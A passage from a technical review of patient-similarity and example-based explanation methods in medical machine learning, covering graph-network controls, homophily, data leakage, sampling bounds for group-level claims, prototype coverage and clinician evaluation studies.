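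The model also calculates a number between 0 and 1 meant to show how much a prediction relies on the neighbours. Berkani classes 45 test patients as relying mostly on neighbours and 27 as relying mostly on their own data. But the paper uses this number in contradictory ways. A high value gives the neighbours more weight in the main formula but weakens the edges to them in an optional step. Removing all the edges and measuring how much each prediction changes would sort the patients more reliably.

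## Checking whether links between patients carry real information

Removing edges showed that Ingrid's prediction depends on P and Q, but it didn't show whether using them makes the model more accurate. If a network averages each patient with three others, removing the edges will change its predictions even if those three were chosen at random. To find out whether the links help, a developer has to compare the network with models that have no links or incorrect ones.

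### Four controls

1. Train a well-tuned model without a graph on all the same features, including any that determine the edges. If memory scores decide who Ingrid's neighbours are, the comparison model needs her memory score too. Otherwise the graph network could win simply by having more data.
2. Train the same graph network with self-links only, so that each patient's only neighbour is the patient. This keeps the network's design and training procedure but removes everyone else.
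3. Train the network on a random graph in which patients have about as many neighbours as before. If accuracy stays the same, it doesn't matter who the neighbours are.
4. Keep the finished network and shuffle the neighbours, i.e. give each test patient somebody else's.

Shuffling the links between patients shows whether a trained model uses a patient's neighbours, but not whether using them improves its predictions. A model that has learned to rely on neighbours will do badly when given the wrong ones, even if a model trained without any would have done better. Comparing it with a model retrained without neighbours shows whether they help.

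A developer can also replace each patient's neighbours with random patients from the same hospital. If accuracy does not drop, the links probably carry little information beyond which hospital the patient attended.

### Graph networks against well-tuned simple models

In *Are Population Graphs Really as Powerful as Believed?*, Mueller, Starck and colleagues (2024) ran the first three controls on medical data. They tuned their graph networks with at least 200 runs per search, chose the settings on validation patients and averaged the test results over five training runs. The simple models were random forests, ridge models and linear or logistic regression.

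| Task | People (in test set) | Best model without a graph | Best nearest-neighbour graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cognition, mild impairment or Alzheimer's (TADPOLE) | 564 (57) | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| Autism (ABIDE) | 871 (221) | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Cardiovascular disease (UK Biobank) | 2,900 (522) | 70.6% | 69.7% |
| Intensive care for COVID | 65 (16) | 87.5% | 78.8% |
| Age from brain scans and other data (UK Biobank), average error | 6,406 (319) | 3.42 years | 3.35 years |

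The autism result for graphs comes from an earlier paper. A graph did better only on predicting brain age, by about 24 days, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.06).

The small test sets limit what these results can establish. On TADPOLE, the random forest classified 54 of 57 patients correctly, and the graph network averaged 53.6. The 95% interval for the random forest's accuracy runs from about 86% to 98%, so a real gain of a few points from the graph could easily have gone unnoticed. The results are best read as showing no clear advantage for graphs, rather than as evidence that they did worse.

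Earlier papers reported large gains mostly because they compared graph networks with weak models. One compared a graph network that scored 94.1% on TADPOLE with a linear classifier that scored 70.2%. Mueller and colleagues roughly reproduced the graph network's result, getting 93.3% from the same kind of network, but their random forest did just as well. They also found papers that gave the simple model fewer features than the graph network.

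A common argument for patient graphs is that they combine different kinds of data, with scan measurements describing each patient and clinical data determining the edges. Mueller and colleagues tested this by predicting brain age. Ridge regression on the scans alone had an average error of 3.51 years. Adding the clinical data as edges, with a graph network called GraphSAGE, gave an error of 3.68 years, while adding them to the ridge regression as extra columns gave 3.42. An edge reduces two patients' clinical data to a single judgement of similarity, so it's not surprising that the columns were more useful.

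### Random links and no links

The next table shows results for four types of graph network whose graphs stayed fixed during training. For brain age, these networks used only scan measurements. Guessing the average age for everyone would give an error of 6.41 years.

| Network | TADPOLE: self-links | TADPOLE: random | TADPOLE: nearest | Brain age: self-links | Brain age: random | Brain age: nearest |
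|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 87.7% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 4.03 | 3.88 | 4.18 |
| GraphConv | 89.1% | 88.4% | 90.9% | 3.98 | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| GCN | 90.2% | 79.7% | 74.4% | 4.02 | 6.22 | 4.34 |
| GAT | 63.9% | 79.3% | 79.0% | 3.95 | 6.40 | 4.29 |

On brain age, every network did better with self-links than with links to nearest neighbours. On TADPOLE, GraphSAGE's three results are within about one patient of each other.

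GraphSAGE tolerates random links because it treats a patient's own data separately from the neighbours':

$$x_i^{\text{new}}=W_1x_i+W_2\cdot\text{average of the neighbours' data}$$

If the neighbours are useless, training can shrink the weights in $W_2$ so that the network relies on the patient's own data. A GCN applies one set of weights to the patient and the neighbours together, much like the average in Ingrid's example, so training can't remove the neighbours' contribution and keep the patient's. Its accuracy on TADPOLE fell from 90.2% with self-links to 74.4% with nearest neighbours. Edge removal on that network would probably identify many influential neighbours, but most of that influence would be harmful.

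The random graph on TADPOLE is a weaker control than it looks because it has almost no links. Mueller and colleagues linked each pair of people with a probability of 0.001, which gives each of the 564 people about 0.6 neighbours on average, compared with five in most of the nearest-neighbour graphs. For brain age, the same probability gives about six neighbours, so that comparison is fairer.

The 94.0% in the first table came from a GraphSAGE network that started with edges between nearest neighbours and redrew them during training. The same design reached 92.3% when it started from random edges, a difference of one patient in 57. Mueller and colleagues didn't shuffle the neighbours in their trained networks, so their results don't show how much each network relied on those neighbours.

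### Why similar neighbours may not help

Researchers often judge a patient graph by its homophily, the share of a patient's neighbours who have the same label as the patient, averaged over all patients:

$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\frac{\text{number of }v\text{'s neighbours with the same label as }v}{\text{number of }v\text{'s neighbours}}$$

Here $V$ is the set of patients. If Ingrid, P and Q have Alzheimer's and R doesn't, Ingrid contributes 2/3 to the average.

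A homophily score means little without a comparison, because random links already give 0.82 if 90% of patients are healthy. *Extended Graph Assessment Metrics for Regression and Weighted Graphs* (Mueller, Starck and colleagues, 2023) defines a version for outcomes such as age, which rescales the outcomes to run from 0 to 1 and then subtracts the average difference between neighbours from 1. The random brain-age graph gets a seemingly good score of 0.74 on this measure, even though its edges carry no information.

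High homophily didn't guarantee a gain either. The GAT in the table reached 79.0% on a nearest-neighbour TADPOLE graph with a homophily of 0.90, and 79.3% on the random graph, with a homophily of 0.43. It did worst with self-links, which have a perfect homophily of 1 because each patient is linked only to themselves and so to the same label.

The main reason is probably that the edges come from features the model already has. If Ingrid's scan looks like Alzheimer's, her nearest neighbours' scans do too, and most of those people will have the disease, so homophily is high. But their records mostly repeat what her own scan shows. And if her scan is misleading, her neighbours will tend to be misleading too.

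Mueller and colleagues also used the true labels to draw artificial graphs, so they could set homophily to any value. On TADPOLE, graph networks beat the simple models only when homophily was very high or very low. Most of the graphs they had built from patients' features had a homophily of around 0.7 or 0.8, where the networks did no better. Very low homophily can help because neighbours who reliably have a different diagnosis are also informative. With two classes and a homophily of 0, for example, a patient always has the opposite diagnosis to their neighbours. A clinic couldn't build the artificial graphs, because it would need to know each new patient's diagnosis in advance.

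Links can help when they contain information the features don't. On CORA, a standard dataset of research papers, graph networks reached 85.4% with the real citations between papers and 76.9% with nearest-neighbour links, while a ridge classifier without a graph reached 78.6%. In medicine, the Finnish family graph is more like the citation graph than a similarity graph, because a model couldn't work out kinship from a patient's own blood tests. Mueller and colleagues suggest genetic similarity and geography as other sources of useful links.

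Homophily is also only weakly related to the benefit of using a graph in a neighbouring field. *OmicsGBench* (2026) tested 96 graphs built from known interactions between proteins and found a correlation of 0.22 between homophily and the advantage of graph-based networks over a network without a graph.

### Results since 2024

Some newer papers still report better results with patient graphs. *Beyond Phenotypic Similarity* (2026) finds that graph-based models generally outperform support vector machines and ordinary neural networks at diagnosing brain disorders, and attributes this to the simpler models' inability to use relations between people. Testing that explanation requires the self-link and random-graph controls, because a more elaborate network may perform better for other reasons, including better tuning.

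Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran both of those controls in *HGASurv*, which provides the best recent evidence for patient graphs. Their model predicts cancer survival from genetic data and microscope images of the tumour, and links patients with similar clinical data. They split the data by patient into five parts and tested on each in turn. The table gives the average C-index, which is the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks in the right order of survival (0.5 is chance).

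| Final stage of the model | Use of clinical data | Brain tumours | Bladder cancer | Womb cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | None | 0.803 | 0.655 | 0.616 |
| Ordinary network | As extra features | 0.824 | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Graph network, self-links | None | 0.822 | 0.681 | 0.681 |
| Graph network, random links | None | 0.820 | 0.681 | 0.666 |
| Graph network, clinical links | To draw the edges | 0.854 | 0.692 | 0.721 |

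Their random graph roughly preserves how many neighbours each patient has, which makes it a better control than the one used on TADPOLE. Clinical links beat random ones for all three cancers, so the choice of neighbours does seem to matter.

Yu and colleagues conclude that clinical data are more useful for drawing edges than as extra features, but their comparison doesn't isolate this effect. For two of the three cancers, the graph network with self-links beats the ordinary network that has the clinical data, even though it uses no clinical data and no information from other patients. So the graph network's final stage is better for reasons unrelated to links between patients. The comparison needs a self-link graph network with the clinical data as extra features. The results also vary a lot between the five parts (the standard deviation for womb cancer is 0.098), and a rival method without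 a patient graph reached 0.756 on womb cancer.

A related problem affects graphs of a single patient's brain, where the nodes are brain regions. *Bias, Measurement Error, and Double-Dipping* (2026) used the autism dataset from Mueller and colleagues' study and estimated each person's graph from their own scan. In the most realistic set-up, no graph significantly improved on using none.

### Comparing patients without drawing a graph

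A model can use other patients' records even if nobody draws any edges. Kossen, Band and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Between Datapoints*, introduced the Non-Parametric Transformer, which takes a whole table of records as input, with the test patients' labels hidden. The network then uses attention to decide how much each record should draw on every other. It computes two lists of numbers for every record, a query $q$ and a key $k$, and gives record $j$ the following weight in the update of record $i$:

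$$w_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{h}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{h}}}$$

where $h$ is the length of the lists. A high weight means that $i$'s query matches $j$'s key. The network alternates this step with attention between the features of each single record. In effect it learns its own patient graph, with an edge between every pair of records.

Attention weights are as unreliable here as in a drawn graph, so Kossen and colleagues directly tested whether predictions depended on other records. For each prediction, they left the record being predicted unchanged and shuffled each column independently across the other records. Each column kept its overall range of values, but the other records no longer made sense.

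| Dataset | Change after shuffling the other records |
|---|---|
| Yacht | Error 52% higher |
| Protein | Error 21% higher |
| Concrete | Error 7% higher |
| Income | Accuracy 1.1 points lower |
| Forest | Accuracy 0.1 points lower |
| Breast Cancer | No change in accuracy |

The same design relied heavily on other records for some tasks and apparently not at all for the breast cancer data. For a breast cancer prediction, a list of the most-attended patients would show a doctor cases that made no measurable difference to the model's accuracy. The shuffling test takes little computation, so developers can run it before showing anyone such a list.

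Kossen and colleagues also deleted other records one at a time, keeping those whose removal noticeably changed the prediction. The kept records were on average more similar to the test record than the deleted ones, which suggests that similar cases have more influence in this kind of model.

#### Models that read the training patients each time

TabPFN, the best-known tabular foundation model, learns a general method of prediction from millions of artificial datasets, after which its weights stay fixed. To use it on real patients, a developer gives it labeled training cases and the new patient's data, and it produces a prediction in one pass. "Fitting" the model just means storing the training data (McCarter, 2025, *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*), so a hospital that shares a fitted TabPFN is also sharing its patients' records.

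*TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a recent version of TabPFN, lists clinical uses including diagnosing cardiovascular disease and telling spinal infections apart. In *Accelerometry-Derived Digital Biomarkers for Cardiometabolic Risk* (2026), an earlier version read all 828 training cases for every prediction.

The self-link control makes no sense for these models, because without other patients they have no information about the task. A developer can still compare them with a model that doesn't consult training cases when it predicts. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. TabPFN-3 scored higher on small datasets for diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885), but XGBoost scored higher on the hospital databases MIMIC (0.819 against 0.792) and eICU (0.792 against 0.759).

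These models do have one advantage for example-based explanation, because a developer can measure a training case's influence on Maria's score by leaving the case out of the input and running the model again, without retraining. Doing this for all 828 training cases takes 828 runs per patient.

Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, estimate all these influences from a single run. They take the model's embeddings and fit a simple linear model to them. The influence of training case $z$ on patient $x$ is then

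$$(m_x^\top H^{-1}m_z)\,(r_x^\top r_z)$$

where $m$ is a case's embedding and $r$ is the linear model's error on it. The first factor measures how similar the two embeddings are, given the rest of the data (which $H$ summarises). The second is positive when the linear model errs in the same direction on both. A positive product means that giving $z$ more weight would improve the fit to $x$.

On 38 general datasets, the method took under three seconds and was good at finding wrong labels. It is less convincing as an explanation of one patient's prediction. For one of the two models tested, its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the results of removing cases when measuring a case's effect on the prediction of its own label, but only 0.33 when measuring its average effect on other cases. If a hospital has the time and computing power for the 828 runs, it seems well worth doing them to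 get the exact answer.

### Four ways for the answer to leak

Links between patients can also look useful because of leakage, where a model has information in testing that it wouldn't have in real use. Models that compare patients are especially vulnerable, because a single leaked record can become a test patient's closest neighbour.

In a deliberately extreme test, Kossen and colleagues gave their transformer a copy of every test record with the answer filled in. The model learned to find the copy and use its answer, and its predictions had a correlation of 99.9% with the copied values. When they changed the answer in a copy, the prediction changed to match.

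Repeat visits can have a similar effect by accident. Suppose Ingrid came to the clinic in two consecutive years and the developer splits the records at random. Her first visit, with her diagnosis attached, may end up in the training data and her second in the test set. The model can then classify the second visit correctly just by matching it to the first. The Alzheimer's study with eleven experts reports repeat records of this kind. A clinic may have a returning patient's old diagnosis on file, so using an earlier visit isn't always a leak, but accuracy measured that way applies only to returning patients.

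Near-duplicate images have the same effect as repeat visits. They include neighbouring slices of one CT scan, rotated copies made to enlarge the dataset, and one X-ray that appears in two public collections under different names.

Filling in missing values by class, as the Alzheimer's study also reports doing, can leak the diagnosis. Suppose the average memory score is 0.90 among people with normal cognition and −0.80 among people with Alzheimer's. If every missing score in the second group becomes −0.80, that exact value reveals the diagnosis. It also makes these patients look more alike, so a similarity graph links them to each other and its homophily rises. In the clinic, nobody could fill in Ingrid's missing score this way, because the model is supposed to predict her diagnosis. The safe method is to fill gaps with the average of all training patients, whatever their diagnosis.

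The fourth kind of leak occurs when the training graph includes test patients. Boll and colleagues put every patient in their heart failure study into one graph before dividing them into training, validation and test sets. Mueller and colleagues also had all patients in the graph during training. The test patients' labels stay hidden, but their features can reach the training patients' embeddings through the edges, and test patients can be linked to each other. A future patient wouldn't have been in the graph during training. This leak is milder than a visible diagnosis, and its effect may be small. To measure it, a developer can build the graph from training patients only, then add each test patient separately, with links only to training patients.

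### Finding leaks in a list of nearest cases

A similar-case search is a good way to detect the first three kinds of leak. Suppose Ingrid's test record shows a 74-year-old woman at clinic A with a memory score of −0.80, and the search returns these training records:

| Distance | Age | Sex | Clinic | Memory score | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 73 | Female | A | −0.74 | Alzheimer's |
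| 0.31 | 70 | Male | B | −0.80 | Alzheimer's |
| 0.32 | 78 | Female | C | −0.80 | Alzheimer's |
| 0.34 | 69 | Male | A | −0.80 | Alzheimer's |

The first record is far closer than the rest and is probably Ingrid a year earlier. The other three have little in common apart from a memory score of exactly −0.80, which suggests that someone filled in the score based on class.

A developer can run this search for every test record, sort the results by distance and inspect the closest few dozen pairs. Patient numbers identify repeat visits, and for images without them, a network like the one that matches chest X-rays of the same person could help. Searching by both raw data and embeddings is useful because a brightness change can make a pixel comparison miss a duplicate. Even then, the search may not find every repeat patient, because two visits several years apart may not look alike.

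The next step is to measure how much these matches inflate the model's accuracy by calculating it separately for test records with and without a match in the training data. If half the test records have a match and the model gets 96% of those right but only 72% of the others, its overall accuracy is 84%, but the hospital should expect 72% for new patients.

To handle repeat visits, the developer should split the data by patient, so that all of a person's records and images are in the same training, validation or test set. Duplicates must be removed first, because a copy under a different name could end up in a different set. Filling in missing values, rescaling features and drawing edges should come after the split, using training patients only. If the model is meant for new hospitals, the developer should also keep whole hospitals out of the training data.

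Repeat visits can still cause problems when they are all in the training set. *When Repeated Measurements Hurt Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that giving TabPFN several readings from the same site as separate rows can make its predictions worse, although another model kept benefiting from up to 256 readings. The data weren't medical, but a patient with twenty visits could plausibly outweigh patients with one. Comparing predictions based on the full training data with predictions based on one record per patient would show whether this happens.

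The patient-level split also has to come before the graph controls. If Ingrid has visits on both sides of the split, a nearest-neighbour graph will link her to her own earlier record, while a random graph almost never will. The real links would then perform much better than the random ones, even if other people's records didn't help.

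## Moving from single cases to claims about groups

The controls for patient graphs measure accuracy over a whole test set, but most explanations cover one patient at a time. Readers can easily generalize from a few convincing explanations to how the model treats everyone. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of software that judges whether a text is positive or negative. People see that some strongly emotional words had a large effect on some predictions, and conclude that all such words do. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) found the same tendency in a user study, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. People were also more likely to misread the explanations they found easiest to understand.

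An explanation for one patient may not even hold for the same patient later. Trottet and colleagues examined one patient's nearest neighbours in their arthritis model at two times. At the seventh prediction, the match seemed to depend on sex, disease activity and the affected joints. At the sixteenth, it seemed to depend mainly on the duration of morning stiffness and one of the disease scores.

### Two meanings of "group-level"

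A "group" is a set of features in some papers and a set of patients in others. The Alzheimer's graph study removes a group of features, such as all the brain imaging, from one patient's record, so the explanation is still case-level.

Boll and colleagues retrained their heart failure model without drugs, diagnoses or procedures in turn for all patients. On 952 test patients, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.523 to 0.479 without drugs, 0.506 without diagnoses and 0.516 without procedures. Drug records therefore help this kind of model on average, which is unsurprising because they make up 3,454 of its 4,788 codes. The result doesn't show which patients they help, or how much the original model relied on them, because a retrained model can partly make up for the missing data. A claim about a particular set of patients needs different evidence, starting with data on enough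 of those patients.

### What a few cases can rule out

Suppose a classifier relies on a text marker in the corner of the scan for 10% of patients. Each randomly chosen patient has a 90% chance of not showing this, so four of them will all miss it with probability

$$0.9^4=0.656$$

or about 66%. The chance of seeing it at least once first reaches 95% with 29 patients, since $0.9^{29}$ is 0.047.

The same arithmetic gives an upper limit when none of $n$ random patients shows the behaviour. The 95% upper bound is the frequency $p$ at which such a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

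$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Random patients, none showing the behaviour | Chance of missing a behaviour present in 10% | 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | not usable |
| 4 | 66% | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% | 30% |
| 29 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 3% | 3% |

If four cases show no sign that the model uses the marker, it could still be using it for half of all patients. The 3/n shortcut overestimates this possible share for samples this small but works well from about 30 cases upwards.

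These bounds hold only for random samples. If a researcher picks the clearest examples for a figure, there is no way to calculate what those examples rule out. Repeat visits also count for less, because 29 records from ten people contain less information than 29 from different people.

A single case can prove that a model is capable of a certain behaviour, but it provides almost no evidence of how often that behaviour occurs. For example, if pasting a coloured patch into one malignant image changes the model's prediction to benign, the model can make that mistake, however few images the researcher tried.

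Sampling is only necessary when a person has to look at each explanation. A computer can run edge removal or the pasting test on every test patient. This gives the exact frequency in that set, so the only remaining uncertainty is about future patients.

### One patient for each outcome

Boll and colleagues chose four example patients, one for each combination of true and predicted outcome, from groups of very different sizes. The model's average recall and precision imply about 147 true positives, 67 false negatives, 188 false positives and 550 true negatives. With only one patient sampled from each group, a behaviour that patient doesn't show could still be present in up to 95% of the group. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour present in 10% of a group, they would have needed about 29 patients from that group, or 116 across all four.

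The attention weights in the model's final layer were mostly either high or low, with few in between, so one patient is an especially poor guide to the group. A random patient will show one of the two patterns, but not how common the other is. An average alone would be no better, since it could fall in the middle, where there are hardly any patients.

Sorting patients by whether the prediction was right also confounds the model's behaviour with the labels. The true outcome isn't an input to the model, so the model processes a true positive and a false positive with the same data in the same way. Over the whole test set, Boll and colleagues found that attention patterns were similar for true and false positives, and similar for true and false negatives. This is roughly what one would expect if attention is related to the prediction rather than the true outcome.

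Patients can also move between these groups when the model's calculation stays the same. If the hospital lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, the true negative, which scored 0.44, would become a false positive. The labels come from diagnosis codes, which Boll and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate. If a doctor had failed to code a case of heart failure, a correct prediction of it would count as a false positive.

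To describe how a model behaves, it makes more sense to group patients by something that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as age, hospital or predicted risk. Comparing right and wrong predictions is still useful among patients who received the same prediction. For example, if atrial fibrillation were much more common among false positives than true positives, the model might be giving it too much weight.

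### Effects that cancel out

Explaining every patient and taking the average avoids the sampling problem but can hide effects that go in opposite directions. Suppose a model predicts the risk of dying within a year of an operation, and a developer tests it by adding 5 to each patient's body mass index. The predicted risk rises by 6 percentage points for each of 50 patients under 70. It falls by 6 points for each of 50 older patients, because in the training data a low weight at that age was often a sign of frailty. The average change across the 100 patients is therefore zero.

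*fmeffects* (2023), which describes software for this kind of test, gives the average effect for a group of $n$ patients as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_S^{(i)}+h,\;x_{-S}^{(i)})-f(x^{(i)})\right]$$

where $x_S$ is the feature that changes, $h$ is the size of the change and $x_{-S}$ stands for all the other features. For these 100 patients the result is

$$\frac{50\times 6+50\times(-6)}{100}=0$$

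so body mass index seems not to matter, although it changes every single prediction. With 80 younger patients and 20 older ones, the average would be +3.6, which is too small for the younger patients and has the wrong sign for the older ones.

Averaging the size of the effect and ignoring its direction gives 6 in both cases. This shows that the model uses the feature but hides that the effect's direction differs between the two groups. A developer should also show the spread, for instance with a histogram or the share of patients whose risk went down. The method in *RHALE* (2023) reports both the average effect and how much the effect varies between cases.

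The software in *fmeffects* can also search for the subgroups by fitting a decision tree that splits patients by the size of their effects. In the example, it would probably find the split at age 70. But a tree can find splits in random noise, so any subgroup it finds is a hypothesis to test on other patients.

Something similar may have happened in DAS-Net, where smoking seemed to matter little on average to the choice of neighbours. Trottet and colleagues' map of the embeddings shows one separate cluster of smokers, while other smokers are mixed in with non-smokers. The small average effect could therefore combine a strong effect in some patients with almost none in others. This explanation needs a direct test, because the map reduces many dimensions to two, which can distort distances.

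Even an explanation of one patient's prediction can average across groups without showing it. *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (2021) describes a model that gives a positive prediction above a value of 6 in one group and above 5 in another. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs for slightly altered versions of a case, would put the threshold at about 5.5 if the groups were equally large, which is wrong for both. If one group were much smaller, the estimate would move towards the larger group's threshold, and the smaller group would get the less accurate explanation.

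Small groups also have noisier averages. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), a study of hate speech classifiers, gives the variance of the average for a group of $n$ individuals as $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between individuals. If effects have a standard deviation of 6 points, two groups of nine patients will differ by about 2.3 points on average even when the model treats them identically. The paper recommends bootstrap intervals, calculated by redrawing the patients at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result each time.

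### Choosing prototypes to summarise a dataset

A developer can pick a few patients who together represent the rest, instead of drawing patients at random. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduces MMD-critic, which picks a set of prototypes whose distribution is close to that of the dataset. The method then adds "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly.

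MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two sets of cases. If $Z$ is the set of $m$ prototypes $z_1,\dots,z_m$ and $X$ is the set of $n$ patients $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the formula in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) comes to

$$\text{MMD}^2=\bar k(Z,Z)-2\,\bar k(Z,X)+\bar k(X,X)$$

where $k$ is a similarity that is usually 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones, and $\bar k$ is its average over all pairs with one case from each set. The first term penalises prototypes that resemble each other. The second rewards prototypes that resemble many patients, and the third doesn't depend on the prototypes. The search starts with none and keeps adding whichever patient lowers the total most.

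Suppose nine out of ten patients have the common form of a disease and one has a rare form. For simplicity, two patients have a similarity of 1 if they have the same form and 0 if they don't.

| Number of prototypes | MMD² if all have the common form | MMD² if one has the rare form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.009 |

The rare patient becomes the better choice only at the sixth prototype. In this simplified setting, a form that makes up a share $p$ of patients gets a prototype only when there are more than $1/(2p)$ prototypes. A form found in 1% of patients would need more than 50, far more than most doctors would look through.

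Criticisms are supposed to fill such gaps. MMD-critic finds them with what it calls the witness function:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x,x_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}k(x,z_j)$$

MMD-critic scores each patient by their average similarity to the whole dataset minus their average similarity to the prototypes. If all five prototypes are common patients, the rare patient scores 0.1 − 0 = +0.1, and the remaining common patients score 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The method selects criticisms with large absolute scores, with an extra term that favours criticisms unlike each other. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes criticisms as coming from parts of the data that the prototypes under-represent, but they can also come from over-represented parts, where scores are negative. A developer who wants only patients the prototypes under-represent should keep only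 the positive scores.

Even then, a rare disease may not rank first. In the simplified setting, a form found in 1% of patients can't score above 0.01, so a larger gap in the coverage of a common form would outrank it. Searching separately within each diagnosis is safer.

The evidence that criticisms help people is thin. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides with the same title as the paper, reproduces the original pilot study, in which four people assigned animal photographs to one of six groups. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 55% with randomly chosen examples. They also took longer with criticisms, 1.37 minutes per question instead of 1.04. A later comparison, *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), says that criticisms always help, but in its table MMD-critic scores 50.64 with them and 53.18 without.

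MMD-critic run on raw records summarises the dataset but does not explain the classifier. Running it on the classifier's embeddings, separately for each predicted class, would at least show what kinds of patient the classifier groups together.

### Patients left without a prototype

The best measurements of coverage come from mammography. In *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) trained three prototype classifiers on a public dataset that describes each lesion in detail. These descriptions combine into 132 categories, such as "mass, oval, circumscribed". For each prototype, the researchers took the ten best-matching training patches and, if any contained the centre of a lesion, assigned the prototype to the category that appeared most often. Coverage is the share of the 132 categories with at least one prototype.

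| Model | Prototypes in use | Prototypes that match a lesion | Categories covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 400 | 36% | 12% |
| BRAIxProtoPNet++ | 400 | 30% | 25% |
| PIP-Net | 90 | 28% | 10% |

Even the best model had no prototype for three-quarters of the categories. In one run, 135 of its 400 prototypes matched a lesion, but they covered only 33 categories. BRAIxProtoPNet++ may have done better than ProtoPNet because it takes every prototype from a different training image. Many of ProtoPNet's prototypes were duplicates, including several of the chest muscle at the edge of the image.

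Full coverage isn't realistic with 2,458 training images, fewer than 20 per category on average, so these figures probably overstate the problem in that respect. They probably also understate it, because a prototype counts as covering a category even if only a few of its ten patches show it. Pathak and colleagues don't report which categories were missing, so their results don't establish that rare lesions fared worse than common ones.

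For rare diseases, most of the evidence is indirect. Many classifiers use the average embedding of a class as its only prototype. *Balanced Few-Shot Episodic Learning for Accurate Retinal Disease Diagnosis* (2025) notes that for rare eye diseases this average is less reliable because it comes from very few patients. *T-DuMpRa* (2026) adds that a single average hides subtypes and differences between imaging devices. The average of two unlike subtypes may not resemble any patient. The paper therefore divides each class into clusters and gives each cluster its own prototype.

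The evidence on minority patients is weaker still. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that prototypes drawn mostly from the majority may not be informative for other patients. This is plausible, and the MMD-critic arithmetic shows how it could happen, but the survey gives no measurements from patients.

Several methods try to protect small groups:

- Song and colleagues give every label the same number of prototypes in their model for electrocardiograms, and ProtoPNet does this too. A rare diagnosis can't lose its place, but an unusual form of a common diagnosis still can.
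- *Fair k-Center Clustering for Data Summarization* (2019) chooses examples so that everyone is close to at least one, while controlling how many come from each demographic group. The developer has to know which group each patient belongs to.
- Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *UniPROT*, give all prototypes equal weight. They found that k-medoids, a standard method that picks central cases, tends to give minority classes a low weight. Equal weights improved accuracy for small classes in sets of digits and everyday photographs.

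Equal weights don't guarantee coverage. MMD-critic also weights its prototypes equally, but it selected the rare patient sixth. Equal weights also hide how common each type of patient is. Doctors would probably be best served by prototypes shown at the same size, each labeled with the number of patients it represents.

### A procedure for claims about groups

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a classifier doesn't rely on the scanner's text marker in women over 70.

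1. Define the group and the behaviour before looking at any explanations. Here the group is every woman over 70 in the test set, and the behaviour might be a change of at least 5 percentage points when the marker disappears. Defining the group afterwards makes it easy to leave out awkward patients.
2. Test everyone in the group if a computer can do it. Otherwise, draw patients at random, one record each, and decide the number in advance. Twenty-nine is enough to detect a behaviour present in 10% of patients, but not to measure it well. If 6 of the 29 showed it, the 95% interval would run from about 10% to 38%.
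3. Report the spread of effects as well as the average, including how many patients moved in each direction. If the explanation uses prototypes, report how many patients in the group have one within a set distance, and list the diagnoses and subtypes that have none. Do this for each subgroup, because good coverage of the majority can hide a group with no coverage.
4. Include patients whom the model got wrong, which the diagnosis task in the Alzheimer's study did not. If errors are rare, draw extra ones and report them separately, so they don't distort the overall frequency.
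5. Repeat the test on new patients, preferably from another hospital, with the same definitions. This matters most when the pattern came from a search. If a developer tests ten independent subgroups at the usual 5% level and the model treats them all alike, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will appear to differ.

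## Evaluating the explanations with clinicians

Generating an explanation for every patient shows how the model behaves, but not how doctors use the explanations. A faithful list of similar cases might help a radiologist catch the model's mistake, or it might persuade her to accept it. Finding out which happens requires a study with clinicians, and the answer depends heavily on what the study measures.

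### What a study can measure

The table lists the main measures from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Measure | Minimum design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Show clinicians several explanations and ask which they prefer | People can like a display that misleads them |
| Reported trust and understanding | Collect ratings for the same patients with and without each explanation | More trust is only good if the model deserves it |
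| Predicting the model | Hide the prediction for new patients, ask clinicians to guess it, and compare them with clinicians who saw no explanations | Clinicians can often guess by diagnosing the patient |
| Accuracy when the model is right | Compare the prediction alone with the prediction plus an explanation | Any display that makes people agree will do well |
| Accuracy when the model is wrong | The same comparison, with enough wrong predictions to give a clear result | The study needs more errors than a good model normally makes |

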